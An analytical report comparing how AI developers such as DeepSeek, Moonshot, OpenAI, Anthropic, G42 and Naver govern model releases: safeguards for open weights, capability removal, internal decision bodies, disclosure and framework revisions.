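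Phoenix Technology lists three possible remedies for a release whose residual risk is unacceptable: pausing the release, switching to another version of the model, and removing a dangerous capability. Pausing gives staff time but does not change the model. Switching versions helps if the problem arose late in training and an earlier version lacks it. Removing the capability is the most promising remedy for open-weight models, because it changes what people download.

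To catch problems that appear gradually, DeepSeek also assesses models during training, at deployment and at major updates. If a safety score drops or changes unexpectedly, staff trace the cause and adjust the training data, the training method or their detection tools, according to 观察者网. They can then replace the faulty version of a hosted model, but if people have already downloaded the weights, they can only publish a better version, and users may not switch to it.

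### Safeguards that survive a download

Most familiar safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Take those away and the list looks quite different:

| Safeguard | Hosted service | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and answers | Block many dangerous requests | Missing unless the user installs them |
| Account bans | Slow down known abusers | No accounts to close |
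| Monitoring of use | Can reveal an attack in progress | The developer sees nothing |
| Protection against theft | Keeps the other controls meaningful | No longer has a purpose |
| Training the model to refuse | Helps, though attackers find ways round it | Present, but retraining can remove it |
| Removing dangerous training data | Limits what the model can do | Present, and harder to reverse |
| Licence terms | The developer can cut off violators | The developer can only complain or sue |

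Protecting model weights from theft matters until the developer publishes them, particularly during a staged rollout. If someone steals the weights while vetted partners are testing them, the later stages are pointless.

DeepSeek's own measures fall into three layers. The first is in training, where staff vet data sources, filter the data, and later train the model on high-quality labelled examples. The second is the guardrails on its servers. The third applies to open-weight releases, for which DeepSeek publishes a model card, a technical report where applicable, and licence and acceptable-use terms that cover the harms in its policy. After release, it follows news and research about its models and takes reports from the public.

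The measures in the third layer are useful, but mainly to honest users. A hospital that runs DeepSeek's model can read the model card and add its own filter, while a criminal can ignore the licence. DeepSeek may use feedback after release to improve its next model, but it can't fix the copies already in circulation. For open weights, nearly all the real protection therefore has to come from training or from the decision not to release.

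*The problem with DeepSeek*, an article on the news site Transformer, makes the same point more bluntly, calling guardrails on open-weight models "trivial to remove". It gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies remained in circulation.

### Removing a capability before release: Kimi K3.1 Pro

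Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, has no known framework but provides the clearest recent example of capability removal. Its previous open-weight model, Kimi K3, gave it good reason to remove capabilities. British and American government evaluators tested K3's hacking ability shortly before its weights became public in July 2026 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 was well behind the best closed models. On 41 tasks involving the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. But K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

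In October 2026 Moonshot launched a stronger successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter article based on the company's own launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Staff traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. They removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

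To measure the effect of the cuts, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained without them. It tested whether each could write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model supplied.

| Model | Tasks solved |
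|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, tested by Moonshot | 85.7% |

Both the K3 and the DeepSeek figures come from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. The model still solves four out of five such tasks, which makes it a capable hacking tool. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement, and Moonshot could hardly remove that skill without ruining the product.

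Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models. It doesn't want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking capability, and it judges K3.1 Pro to be less capable at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This comparison has the same weakness as DeepSeek's upper tier boundary, because companies can monitor and block the users of a closed model but not people who run an open one themselves.

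Under DeepSeek's rule, the 9.5-point reduction in K3.1 Pro's score could have removed the need for a red-line analysis, while leaving the model far better at hacking than its predecessor. If this were the only cyber test and V4.1-Flash the strongest open model, the version without the reduction would have scored above the open reference and been placed in L2 or higher. The released version scores below the reference and would be L1. Relative tiers give developers an incentive to reduce each model's capabilities just enough to score below the reference.

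It is also uncertain how long the reduction will last in downloaded copies. Accounts of software flaws are easy to find, so someone with enough computing power could retrain the model on the missing material. That takes more effort than switching off a filter and would probably deter casual users, but not a well-funded criminal group. Moonshot could test how durable the reduction is by retraining its own model on the removed data and measuring how quickly the score returns to 90.5 percent.

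Moonshot described its measure more precisely than any other company in the table, carried it out before publishing the weights, and reported a number for the result. It has not published a rule requiring the same cuts in its next model.

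## Who inside the company decides

Developers leave many of the judgements in their frameworks to their own people. Someone at OpenAI has to decide whether safeguards "sufficiently" reduce a risk, and someone at DeepSeek whether a safety margin is "sufficient". Their decisions may depend on whether their job is to test models or launch them.

The table answers the same five questions for six companies. "Not found" has the same meaning as in earlier sections.

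| Company | Who assesses the risk | Who decides on release | Who can overrule | Who is told | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board of directors | The board's safety committee | Leadership's view stands unless the board reverses it |
| Anthropic (2.2) | Staff, who report on the model's capabilities | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Not found |
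| Google DeepMind | Staff | One or more of three councils | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| DeepSeek | Evaluation teams | Ethics committee, for open weights at L2 and above | Not found | Readers of the model card | Not found |
| G42 | Business units and independent testers | Two committees and the responsible AI team | Unclear | Executive council | Staff escalate breaches, but no rule on whose view prevails |
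| Naver | Service teams, with guidance from the AI Safety Center | Board for final decisions, otherwise unclear | Board | Not found | Not found |

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews a model's test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to release the model, can overrule the group's objections, and accepts any remaining risk.

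OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the board's Safety and Security Committee to review leadership's decisions and demand information, and allows the board to reverse those decisions. When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who would have been reviewing his own decisions. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI also said that the committee could delay a release.

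OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements, also involves the board of its Irish subsidiary, the legal provider of OpenAI's most capable models in the EU. The subsidiary's directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes", but OpenAI doesn't specify whether they could hold back a model in Europe that headquarters had approved.

In the same document, OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform this record "as available and appropriate". If that qualifier applies to the group as well as the experts, OpenAI could complete the record without the group's advice.

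In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The concern is reasonable, but the change would achieve less than it seems to, because leadership could still appoint members who tend to agree with it. The change would also make it harder to hold one person responsible for a bad release. A smaller change might work better. OpenAI could require leadership to send the group's written objections to the board's committee before launching a model against the group's advice.

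Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. Before deploying a model, they must share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. Version 3.0 appears to keep these four parties, although Anthropic now organises much of its review around periodic risk reports.

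Anthropic's policy gives neither the board nor the Trust a veto over a particular release. Telling them beforehand is still useful because it gives directors time to object if there is a problem. If the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer both have to agree, the officer can block a release. In October 2024 Anthropic gave that post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who knows the models extremely well but also helps build them.

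Google DeepMind says that its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council may review its response when a model reaches an alert threshold. It has not specified which has the final say. In 2025 Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, so senior executives were reviewing their own company's plans.

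The Future of Life Institute found it "unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership" at Google DeepMind. It called for clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit. Its criticism of Google DeepMind is more basic than its criticism of OpenAI, because outsiders know who makes the decision at OpenAI and can argue about whether that person should.

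### DeepSeek's ethics committee

DeepSeek's AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee has at least seven members, including one chair and two vice-chairs, according to Yicai's Chinese report. Members come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. Yicai Global calls the safety team the "security" team. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either, and the difference matters because a team that tests models for dangerous behaviour would bring different knowledge to the committee from one that protects servers.

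The committee has to approve any open-weight release at L2 or above. Who approves other releases is less clear. 程 lists the committee's approval as a general condition at L2, which could include models that DeepSeek offers only through its website or API, but both Yicai reports mention it only for open weights. ChinaTechNews reports that open-weight releases and hosted services need separate approvals but doesn't name who approves a hosted service.

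ChinaTechNews also reports that DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be organisationally independent of the teams that manage releases. No other account mentions this rule. If the report is right, the rule is an important protection, because testers would not answer to a manager with a launch date to meet.

The protection is weaker on the committee itself, where staff from the model and product teams help judge the testers' results. The committee also implements the policy it oversees, so it partly checks its own work.

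The outcome of a close case could depend on the voting rule. Suppose each of the seven teams has one member and all seven vote. The model, product and operations members want to release a model, and the safety, legal and policy members object. Under a simple majority, the management member has the deciding vote, and the release could go ahead without support from any of the three teams whose main job is to limit risk. None of the published accounts describes how the committee votes, but Chinese ethics rules suggest a stricter threshold.

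### The Chinese rules behind the committee

The committee's name and size closely match those in China's Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (科技伦理审查办法), which the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other state bodies issued in 2023. The measures took effect on a trial basis that December. They cover universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies, and make each organisation responsible for reviewing its own work.

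An organisation that works in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if its research touches on ethically sensitive areas. The main requirements are:

- The committee has at least seven members, with one chair and one or more vice-chairs.
- Members include technical experts and specialists in fields such as ethics and law. There must be both men and women, and someone from outside the organisation.
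- A decision needs the support of at least two-thirds of the members present.
- The organisation must give the committee staff and money, and protect its ability to review projects independently.
- The organisation registers the committee on a national platform within 30 days of setting it up.

For some projects, a local authority or industry regulator must convene experts for a second review. These include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems used where they could endanger people's safety or health. A project can skip this step if another state approval process already covers its ethics.

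The two-thirds rule would change the result of the vote above. With seven members present, approval would need five votes, so the three who object could block the release. Management would also find it harder to get its way by winning over one member.

It is unclear how far these rules govern DeepSeek's committee when it approves a release. They were written mainly for research projects, where reviewers ask about issues such as consent, privacy and fairness before work begins, whereas DeepSeek's committee must decide whether finished weights are too close to a red line. DeepSeek seems to have given a new job to an existing type of Chinese committee, which is sensible because staff and regulators already understand how it works.

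DeepSeek's committee doesn't clearly meet the measures' requirement for a member from outside the organisation. Published accounts of the company's policy mention outsiders only as experts it may invite. The committee may have an outside member whom those accounts omit, or DeepSeek may have a separate committee for research ethics. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also published draft ethics rules specifically for AI in August 2025, so the general measures may not be the only ones that apply.

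### G42's board and its successors

When G42 launched its framework in February 2025, it put a Frontier AI Governance Board in charge of model compliance, safety protocols and incident response. Its announcement on PR Newswire names four officers:

- Andrew Jackson, Chief Responsible AI Officer, who led the board
- Alexander Trafton, Head of Technology Risk
- Martin Edelman, General Counsel
- Adele O'Herlihy, Head of Responsible AI

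G42 also planned to analyse risks internally with input from outside safety experts, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025). The governance duties in G42's web summary also include investigating non-compliance and documenting design decisions and risk assessments.

Judging by their titles, none of the four ran a product or sales team, so they had less reason than DeepSeek's product staff to favour a launch. None seems to have built models either, so the board would have depended heavily on what developers told it.

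By October 2025 G42 had a more complicated structure. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes four bodies and doesn't mention the original board, which the frontier committee appears to have replaced:

| Body | Main role |
|---|---|
| Responsible AI Executive Council | Sets strategy and approves policies |
| Frontier AI Governance and Sensitive Use Case Committee | Assesses and approves frontier and high-risk uses before deployment |
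| Responsible AI Review Committee | Reviews AI products and monitors them after launch |
| Responsible AI Team | Runs the process from day to day and signs off on projects |

At G42, independent teams test a frontier model, and then the frontier committee and the review committee jointly review it. G42 requires sign-off before the model goes live, but it also makes the Responsible AI Team responsible for signing off on projects. G42 doesn't specify which decision counts if one committee approves a model and the other refuses. Giving each committee a veto would be safest, but the report doesn't make clear whether they have one.

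G42's review committee has the clearest power to stop a project. It can recommend changes, request more safeguards or, in "extreme cases", halt a project that poses unacceptable risks. G42 describes the committee as independent and free of conflicts of interest with any team in the group, but doesn't name its members or say who appoints them.

The executive council is the highest of the four bodies and gets its authority from G42's chief executive. In October 2025 G42 described the council as "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had done little by then. The council reports to G42's board of directors on matters such as staff responsibilities and incentives. These reports could help directors notice a weak safety culture, but they would not necessarily cover a dispute over a particular model.

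G42 also has a procedure for exceptions to its responsible AI policy. A business leader who expects to depart from the policy must ask for approval in advance, and G42 may grant a temporary exception and make someone responsible for ending it. It is unclear whether the procedure also covers exceptions to the frontier framework, which is a separate document.

### Naver's three layers

NAVER divides responsibility among three layers. Service teams apply the framework when they plan services and develop models. The AI Safety Center, part of the Chief Corporate Responsibility Officer's organisation, guides them and works alongside a risk management group. The board of directors, with its Risk Management Committee, is the "final decision-making body" for AI safety matters under the framework.

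The service teams and the center work together through the Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations, or CHEC 2.0. Naver published the first version in 2022 so staff could check a service against the company's ethics principles. The new version adds safety and covers each service from planning to evaluation after launch.

CHEC is a consultation in which the center provides guidance, but Naver doesn't require the center's consent before a launch. Staff evaluate whether a service meets Naver's safety standards, but the framework doesn't specify who makes that determination, whether a failed evaluation stops the launch, or who has the final say if the service team and the center disagree.

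Naver says the center stays independent while supporting the service teams. Those aims can conflict, because someone who helped design a safety measure may be slow to admit that it doesn't work. Naver also seeks advice from independent outside experts on evaluations and important decisions, which would help with this problem if it consulted them on disputed cases.

Naver's board has the strongest formal position of any body in the non-Western frameworks. South Korean law requires large listed companies such as Naver to have a majority of outside directors, so most of the people who make the final decision don't work for the company's managers. But Naver doesn't specify which matters go to the board. The directors can't review every new search feature, and without a rule that sends disputes to them, they will mostly see what managers choose to show them. Naver could fix this by letting the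 center refer any service directly to the Risk Management Committee.

### Testing independence by composition

Members of a decision body count as independent here if they would lose little by refusing a release. A product manager whose bonus depends on a launch is therefore not independent, however honest. The next table applies this test to what is known about each body's members.

| Body | Members who build or ship models | Members from outside the company |
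|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's ethics committee | Yes, from the model, product and operations teams | Experts by invitation |
| G42's original board | Apparently none | None |
| Naver's AI Safety Center | Not found | None, though outside experts advise |
| Naver's board of directors | Some executives | A majority |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Not found | Not found |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | None | All are non-executive directors |
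| Anthropic's two decision makers | Both | None |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | All |
| Google DeepMind's own two councils | Yes, including senior executives | Not found |

The model team knows which test results are fragile, and product managers know how customers actually use a service. A committee without them could approve a dangerous model because none of its members understood the problem. DeepSeek could still use their knowledge by having them give evidence without a vote.

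Safety staff aren't fully independent either. They work for the same chief executive, may own shares in the company and may worry about their careers if they delay an important release. G42's four officers do better on the test than DeepSeek's committee of at least seven, but both groups depend on their employers. A fixed term, or a rule that only the board can remove a member, would protect them more than a change of job title.

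### Power outside the executive line

OpenAI gives a body outside its management the clearest power to stop a release, because its board can reverse the chief executive's decision. Naver also gives its board the final decision, but only in general terms. Anthropic's Trust has indirect power. It can change the directors, who can replace the chief executive, but this could easily take longer than a launch. G42's review committee can halt a project, but the company's transparency report does not show that the committee is outside management. No such power is known at Google DeepMind or DeepSeek. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, still controls the company, according to a Yicai headline from November 2026, so the committee might have no one else to take an objection to.

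A board can also find its legal powers hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, and he returned within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. That dispute wasn't about a particular model, but directors who remember it may hesitate to overrule management on a release that employees and investors want.

Managers sometimes hold back without an outside body forcing them to. According to Yicai, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused internal model training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January. Because delay costs money, these decisions are better evidence of restraint than a statement in a framework, but they are weaker evidence of how the companies handle internal disagreement, since Yicai doesn't report that anyone had to overrule leadership at either one.

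## Publication, reports to government and changes to the framework

Companies make most of the decisions described so far internally. Outsiders can tell whether a developer followed its framework only from what it publishes about each model. A government may learn more, or learn it sooner, if the developer has promised to notify it. Commitments to publish or notify don't help much if the developer can first change the framework without announcing it.

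### What developers promise to publish

OpenAI makes the most detailed promise. For every major deployment, its Preparedness Framework commits the company to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each risk category and its reasons for deploying the model. If the model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or its intellectual property. The information usually appears in a system card.

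In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promises to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deploys a model. It also promises to provide periodic information about internal reports of non-compliance, which is unusual because it covers the company's own failures. Google DeepMind publishes model cards and, since Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, has issued separate reports on its framework tests.

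G42 promises disclosure about the company rather than about individual models. On its web page, it commits to disclosing the framework and to "annual transparency reports". The full framework adds internal audits and an annual external review. G42's directors can use these to check whether staff follow the rules, but the public will see the findings only if G42 publishes them.

G42 has kept its reporting promise at least once. It published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* in October 2025, eight months after the framework, so a yearly schedule would put the next one in late 2026. The report explains which committees approve a model. A reader would need the model's test results to judge whether they were right to approve it.

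DeepSeek is closer to the US developers here because it promises to give reasons in the model card, although Yicai's Chinese report describes the record of an L3 model's safety margin as internal. Readers may learn even less about models DeepSeek offers only through its own servers, because the published accounts link the model card to open-weight releases.

ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek counts outside inspection of a model's behaviour among the benefits of open weights. Researchers can run any test they like on a downloaded model, whereas with a closed model they depend on the access its developer allows. But this inspection starts only after release, and it doesn't reveal what DeepSeek knew when it approved the weights.

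Naver says it will regularly share its safety activities and outcomes in publications such as an "AI Safety Progress Report". It doesn't specify how often, or whether the report will include test results. Its commitments to users are more specific. Naver says it will explain how a service uses AI, and add a clear notice where people could mistake AI output for real content and come to harm. This helps someone reading a search summary, but it doesn't let outside researchers see how Naver's own models performed.

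### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, has tried to measure what Chinese developers publish in practice. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), a summary of Reuters' coverage, gives the main results:

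| Finding | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety result matched to the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Matched result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

A release counts as matched only if a published safety result clearly belongs to that model. A general assurance that the company tests its products would not be enough. This probably explains the 13 releases that are in neither the 31 nor the 813. Their developers presumably disclosed something about safety, but not a result that SemiAnalysis could link to the model.

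This rule excludes some real tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, tested 15 Chinese models in July 2025 but anonymised most of the results it reported, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The anonymised results are public, but customers can't use them to choose between products. SemiAnalysis also acknowledges that companies could have run tests privately, as DeepSeek reportedly did. The count therefore measures disclosure and is weak evidence of how much testing takes place.

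The choice of what to count as a release matters even more. If a developer issues one model in ten sizes and publishes a safety result only for the largest, it has disclosed results for 10 percent of its models when each size is counted separately, but 100 percent when the family is counted as one. The example is realistic, since Alibaba launched its Qwen3 family in eight sizes in April 2025. China Economic Review gives no breakdown by size, family or year. Pooling the years also hides any recent improvement, because the count starts two years before any developer had published a frontier safety framework.

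A rough correction is to assume that nine-tenths of the releases were minor variants that needed no separate result, and that all 31 matched results belonged to the remaining 86 or so. The share with a result would then rise to about 36 percent, but the share with one by launch would still be only about 10 percent. The 3.6 percent figure therefore probably exaggerates the problem, but the conclusion that Chinese developers rarely publish safety results before launch looks fairly robust.

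The timing matters most for open weights, since a result published after launch comes too late for a debate about whether to release the model, though it can still be used to warn users. Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 was published too late for such a debate. It appeared in late November 2026, about a week before DeepSeek's policy. If "0813" refers to 13 August, as seems likely, the assessment came more than three months after that date.

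The SemiAnalysis figures cover only Chinese companies, so they can't show how far these companies lag behind US ones. A fair comparison would apply the same matching rule to US releases. Those include many small open-weight models from Google, Meta and NVIDIA, which would probably lower the US share too.

US developers have also released models without a model card or system card at launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing its model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. These cases drew criticism partly because people had come to expect a card on launch day. The gap between the two countries is probably real for flagship models, but comparing 3.6 percent with an assumed 100 percent isn't a reliable way to estimate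 its size.

### What a government would be told

A good test of these clauses is whether a developer has a written policy of notifying outside authorities when a model exceeds its unacceptable-risk threshold, even if the developer will never release the model. The Future of Life Institute asked developers this in a survey published as *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Including unreleased models matters because thieves could steal them, and because one developer's result may indicate that others are close to the same result.

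The table covers voluntary promises in the frameworks, not reporting duties set by law.

| Company | Who is told | About what | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2.2) | "A relevant U.S. Government entity" | A model that needs more than level 2 protection | No deadline |
| Google DeepMind (3.0) | "Appropriate government authorities" | A model at a critical level whose risk to public safety is material and unmitigated | No deadline |
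| xAI (August 2025) | Law enforcement, as one possible step | An imminent threat of serious harm | No fixed deadline |
| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework 2) | Not found | – | – |
| G42 (summary) | "Regulatory bodies", as collaborators | Not specified | Not specified |
| DeepSeek (summary) | Not found | – | – |
| Naver (2.0) | Not found | – | – |

Anthropic's clause comes closest to passing the institute's test. It depends on the protection a model needs, so it would apply even to a model that Anthropic never released. Claude Opus 4 would have triggered it when Anthropic applied level 3 safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no matching duty, so OpenAI's similar decision about ChatGPT agent did not oblige it to tell anyone. OpenAI works with American and British government testers, but it could stop without breaking the framework.

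Google DeepMind's clause is narrow. The company only "aims" to share information, and only if the risk is unmitigated. If it believes its safeguards are good enough, the clause doesn't call for it to tell anyone that the model reached a critical level. A government would hear mainly about cases where the safeguards had already fallen short, though it might also want to check the safeguards in the other cases.

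The non-Western companies promise cooperation in general terms. G42 says it works with regulators, and Naver works with South Korea's AI Safety Institute and the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body. Neither company specifies a test result that would require it to contact these bodies. The published accounts of DeepSeek's policy do not mention notifying any authority.

The omission of a formal notice clause may matter less at home. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so such a clause would probably add little to what the UAE government can already find out. Chinese officials can likewise ask DeepSeek for information without a prior promise from the company. A public promise might even put off foreign customers. The omission is more serious for other governments, which lack this access even though their citizens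 may use the same models.

### Who may change the text

Frameworks need some revision because tests and threats change quickly, but a developer could relax a rule just as a model is about to break it. Regular reviews do little to prevent this. Approval by someone outside the launch team and a public record of each change help more.

| Company | Review interval | Who approves changes | Record of changes |
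|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2.2) | Not found | Board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Public change log |
| OpenAI (2) | At least yearly | Leadership, after a Safety Advisory Group recommendation | Main changes described with version 2 |
| Google DeepMind (3.0) | At least yearly | Not found | Main changes described in an announcement |
| Microsoft | Discussion every six months | Chief Responsible AI Officer | Updates public "where appropriate" |
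| G42 | Yearly external review | Executive council approves policies | Not found |
| DeepSeek (summary) | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Naver (2.0) | Not found | Unclear, though the board has the final say on AI safety matters | Reasons for the new version, but no list of changes |

Anthropic has the strongest rule on records. It promises to publish each new version before the changes take effect and to log the differences, and it keeps earlier versions available. This lets anyone work out which rules applied on the day it released a model.

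A change log doesn't stop a developer from weakening its rules. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its level 3 safeguards. Critics could object to the change at once because the log listed it. Without a log, they would have had to compare two long documents to find a change of a few words.

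DeepSeek, by contrast, describes its framework as one that can evolve (可演进), according to 每日经济新闻, but the published accounts give no schedule or procedure for this. If DeepSeek did take the file down after a day, as 观察者网 reported, anyone who wants to compare it with a later version will need a saved copy. It is too early to draw strong conclusions from one removal, but a short note on the transparency page would have prevented the speculation.

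### Naver's revision from 2024 to version 2.0

Naver is the only non-Western company in this comparison that has replaced one published framework with another. The table compares the English texts, so its "not found" entries still need to be checked against the Korean texts.

| Provision | 2024 text | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver assesses | AI systems, mainly frontier models | AI services |
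| Loss of control | One of two main risks | Not found |
| Timing of tests | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance | Before and after launch, with no interval |
| Strictest outcome in the matrix | "Do not deploy AI systems" | Impact assessment before launch, then further evaluation |
| Special uses | Authorised users only | Extra assessment or safety measures |
| Dedicated safety body | Future AI Center | AI Safety Center |
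| Final decision | Board or its risk management committee | The same |
| Information for users | Guides on using AI | Explanations, notices and feedback channels |
| Regular public report | Not found | AI Safety Progress Report |

Naver kept the framework's basic design, a grid that sorts cases into four main outcomes. In both versions, it deals with the least risky cases mainly by monitoring them after launch. It also built the framework into its existing ethics consultation and gave its safety governance a clearer structure, both of which it had planned at the end of the 2024 text.

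The biggest loss is the rule in the 2024 text that Naver would not deploy a special-purpose system with a high need for safeguards. Naver described this as something that could happen "in theory", so it probably didn't expect to use the rule often. Staff still determine whether a service meets Naver's safety standards, but the new matrix contains no combination of use and risk that Naver would always turn down.

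Under the 2024 text, Naver would probably have refused to deploy a tool that designs toxic chemicals for a small group of researchers, classing it as a special use with a high need for safeguards. Under version 2.0, the tool could count as a general service with a narrow scope, because chemical research doesn't obviously belong to the "special domain", which covers areas such as health care and energy. Depending on how staff judged the tool's impact, Naver might then only need to prepare suitable safety measures in advance, or even deal with most problems after launch.

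Naver gives three reasons for the new approach: it is putting AI into more of its services, those services increasingly combine several models, and the AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. These are good reasons to add checks on services. Two models could each pass their tests and still create a new problem together, for instance if one finds personal data and the other acts on it. But these reasons don't explain why Naver, which still develops its own models, dropped its three-monthly test of them. It could have kept the model tests and added the service checks.

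Naver left the old text online, which made this comparison possible. It was still available in August 2026, a month after version 2.0 came out. The file isn't a clean record of the 2024 rules, because someone later edited its cover without noting the change in the file. The edit didn't change the governance section, which still gives the job to the Future AI Center.

It also has no notice that a newer version exists, so a reader who finds it through a search engine could easily believe that Naver still tests its frontier models every three months. A dated notice on the old cover would fix that. The new framework also needs to list everything Naver removed and why, starting with the refusal to deploy.

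## What later frameworks took from earlier ones

Google DeepMind published a rule very similar to Naver's three-monthly test a month before Naver's first framework came out, and Anthropic had published one the year before. Naver dropped the test in 2026. If Naver copied the rule, that might help explain why it gave it up so easily, since it may not have worked out what the rule was for, as a company designing one for its own models presumably would have.

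Developers rarely credit each other in these documents, so an analyst usually has to infer borrowing from the texts and their dates.

### How to recognise borrowing

Two frameworks can resemble each other for four reasons:

| Reason | What supports it | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The later developer copied wording or numbers | Both texts contain a phrase or figure that few authors would choose independently | An older text contains it too |
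| The later developer copied the structure and renamed the parts | The parts match in number, order and purpose | The subject itself suggests that order |
| Both developers used a common source | An older text contains the shared material, and both developers signed it, cited it or worked with its authors | The later developer may have seen only the other framework |
| Any author would reach the idea | People in unrelated fields reached it too | The authors may have had more contact than it seems |

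Once the dates are clear, the most useful way to judge whether a later framework borrowed from an earlier one is to ask how many other choices its developer had. Two developers could easily both choose to test every three months, because companies plan by the quarter, but they are much less likely to arrive at the same phrase of six unusual words by chance.

Microsoft's framework rates risks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework did fourteen months earlier. Although Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, the shared scale is weak evidence of copying. Both companies employ many security engineers, who have long used the same four words to rate software vulnerabilities.

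Mistakes are often better evidence of borrowing than matches between the texts. If a rule makes sense in one framework but only half works in another, whoever wrote the second probably adapted it from the first, because nobody would design the flawed version from scratch. An open acknowledgement is better evidence still, although it rarely shows which clauses came from which source.

### Naver's sixfold rule

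In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to test its models "after every 4x jump in effective compute" and every three months. Google DeepMind's first framework set the goal of testing "every 6x in effective compute and for every 3 months of fine-tuning progress". NAVER's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) sets the interval at three months, or less "when performance is seen to have increased six times".

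Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Larger training runs raise effective compute, but fine-tuning and better tools can also make a model more capable with little extra computation, so the US companies combined effective compute with a time limit.

| Developer | Date | Growth that triggers a new test | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
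| Anthropic | September 2023 | 4x effective compute | 3 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | More than 2x effective compute | None fixed |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 6x effective compute | 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Naver | June 2024 | 6x performance | 3 months |

Naver most likely took its multiple of six directly from Google DeepMind, though it credits no source and six is not an unusual number. The three US companies each chose a different multiple, so Naver had no standard figure to adopt, and its own matches only Google DeepMind's. The timing also fits, since Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, Google and Naver both signed the Seoul Commitments four days later, and Naver published its framework on 17 June.

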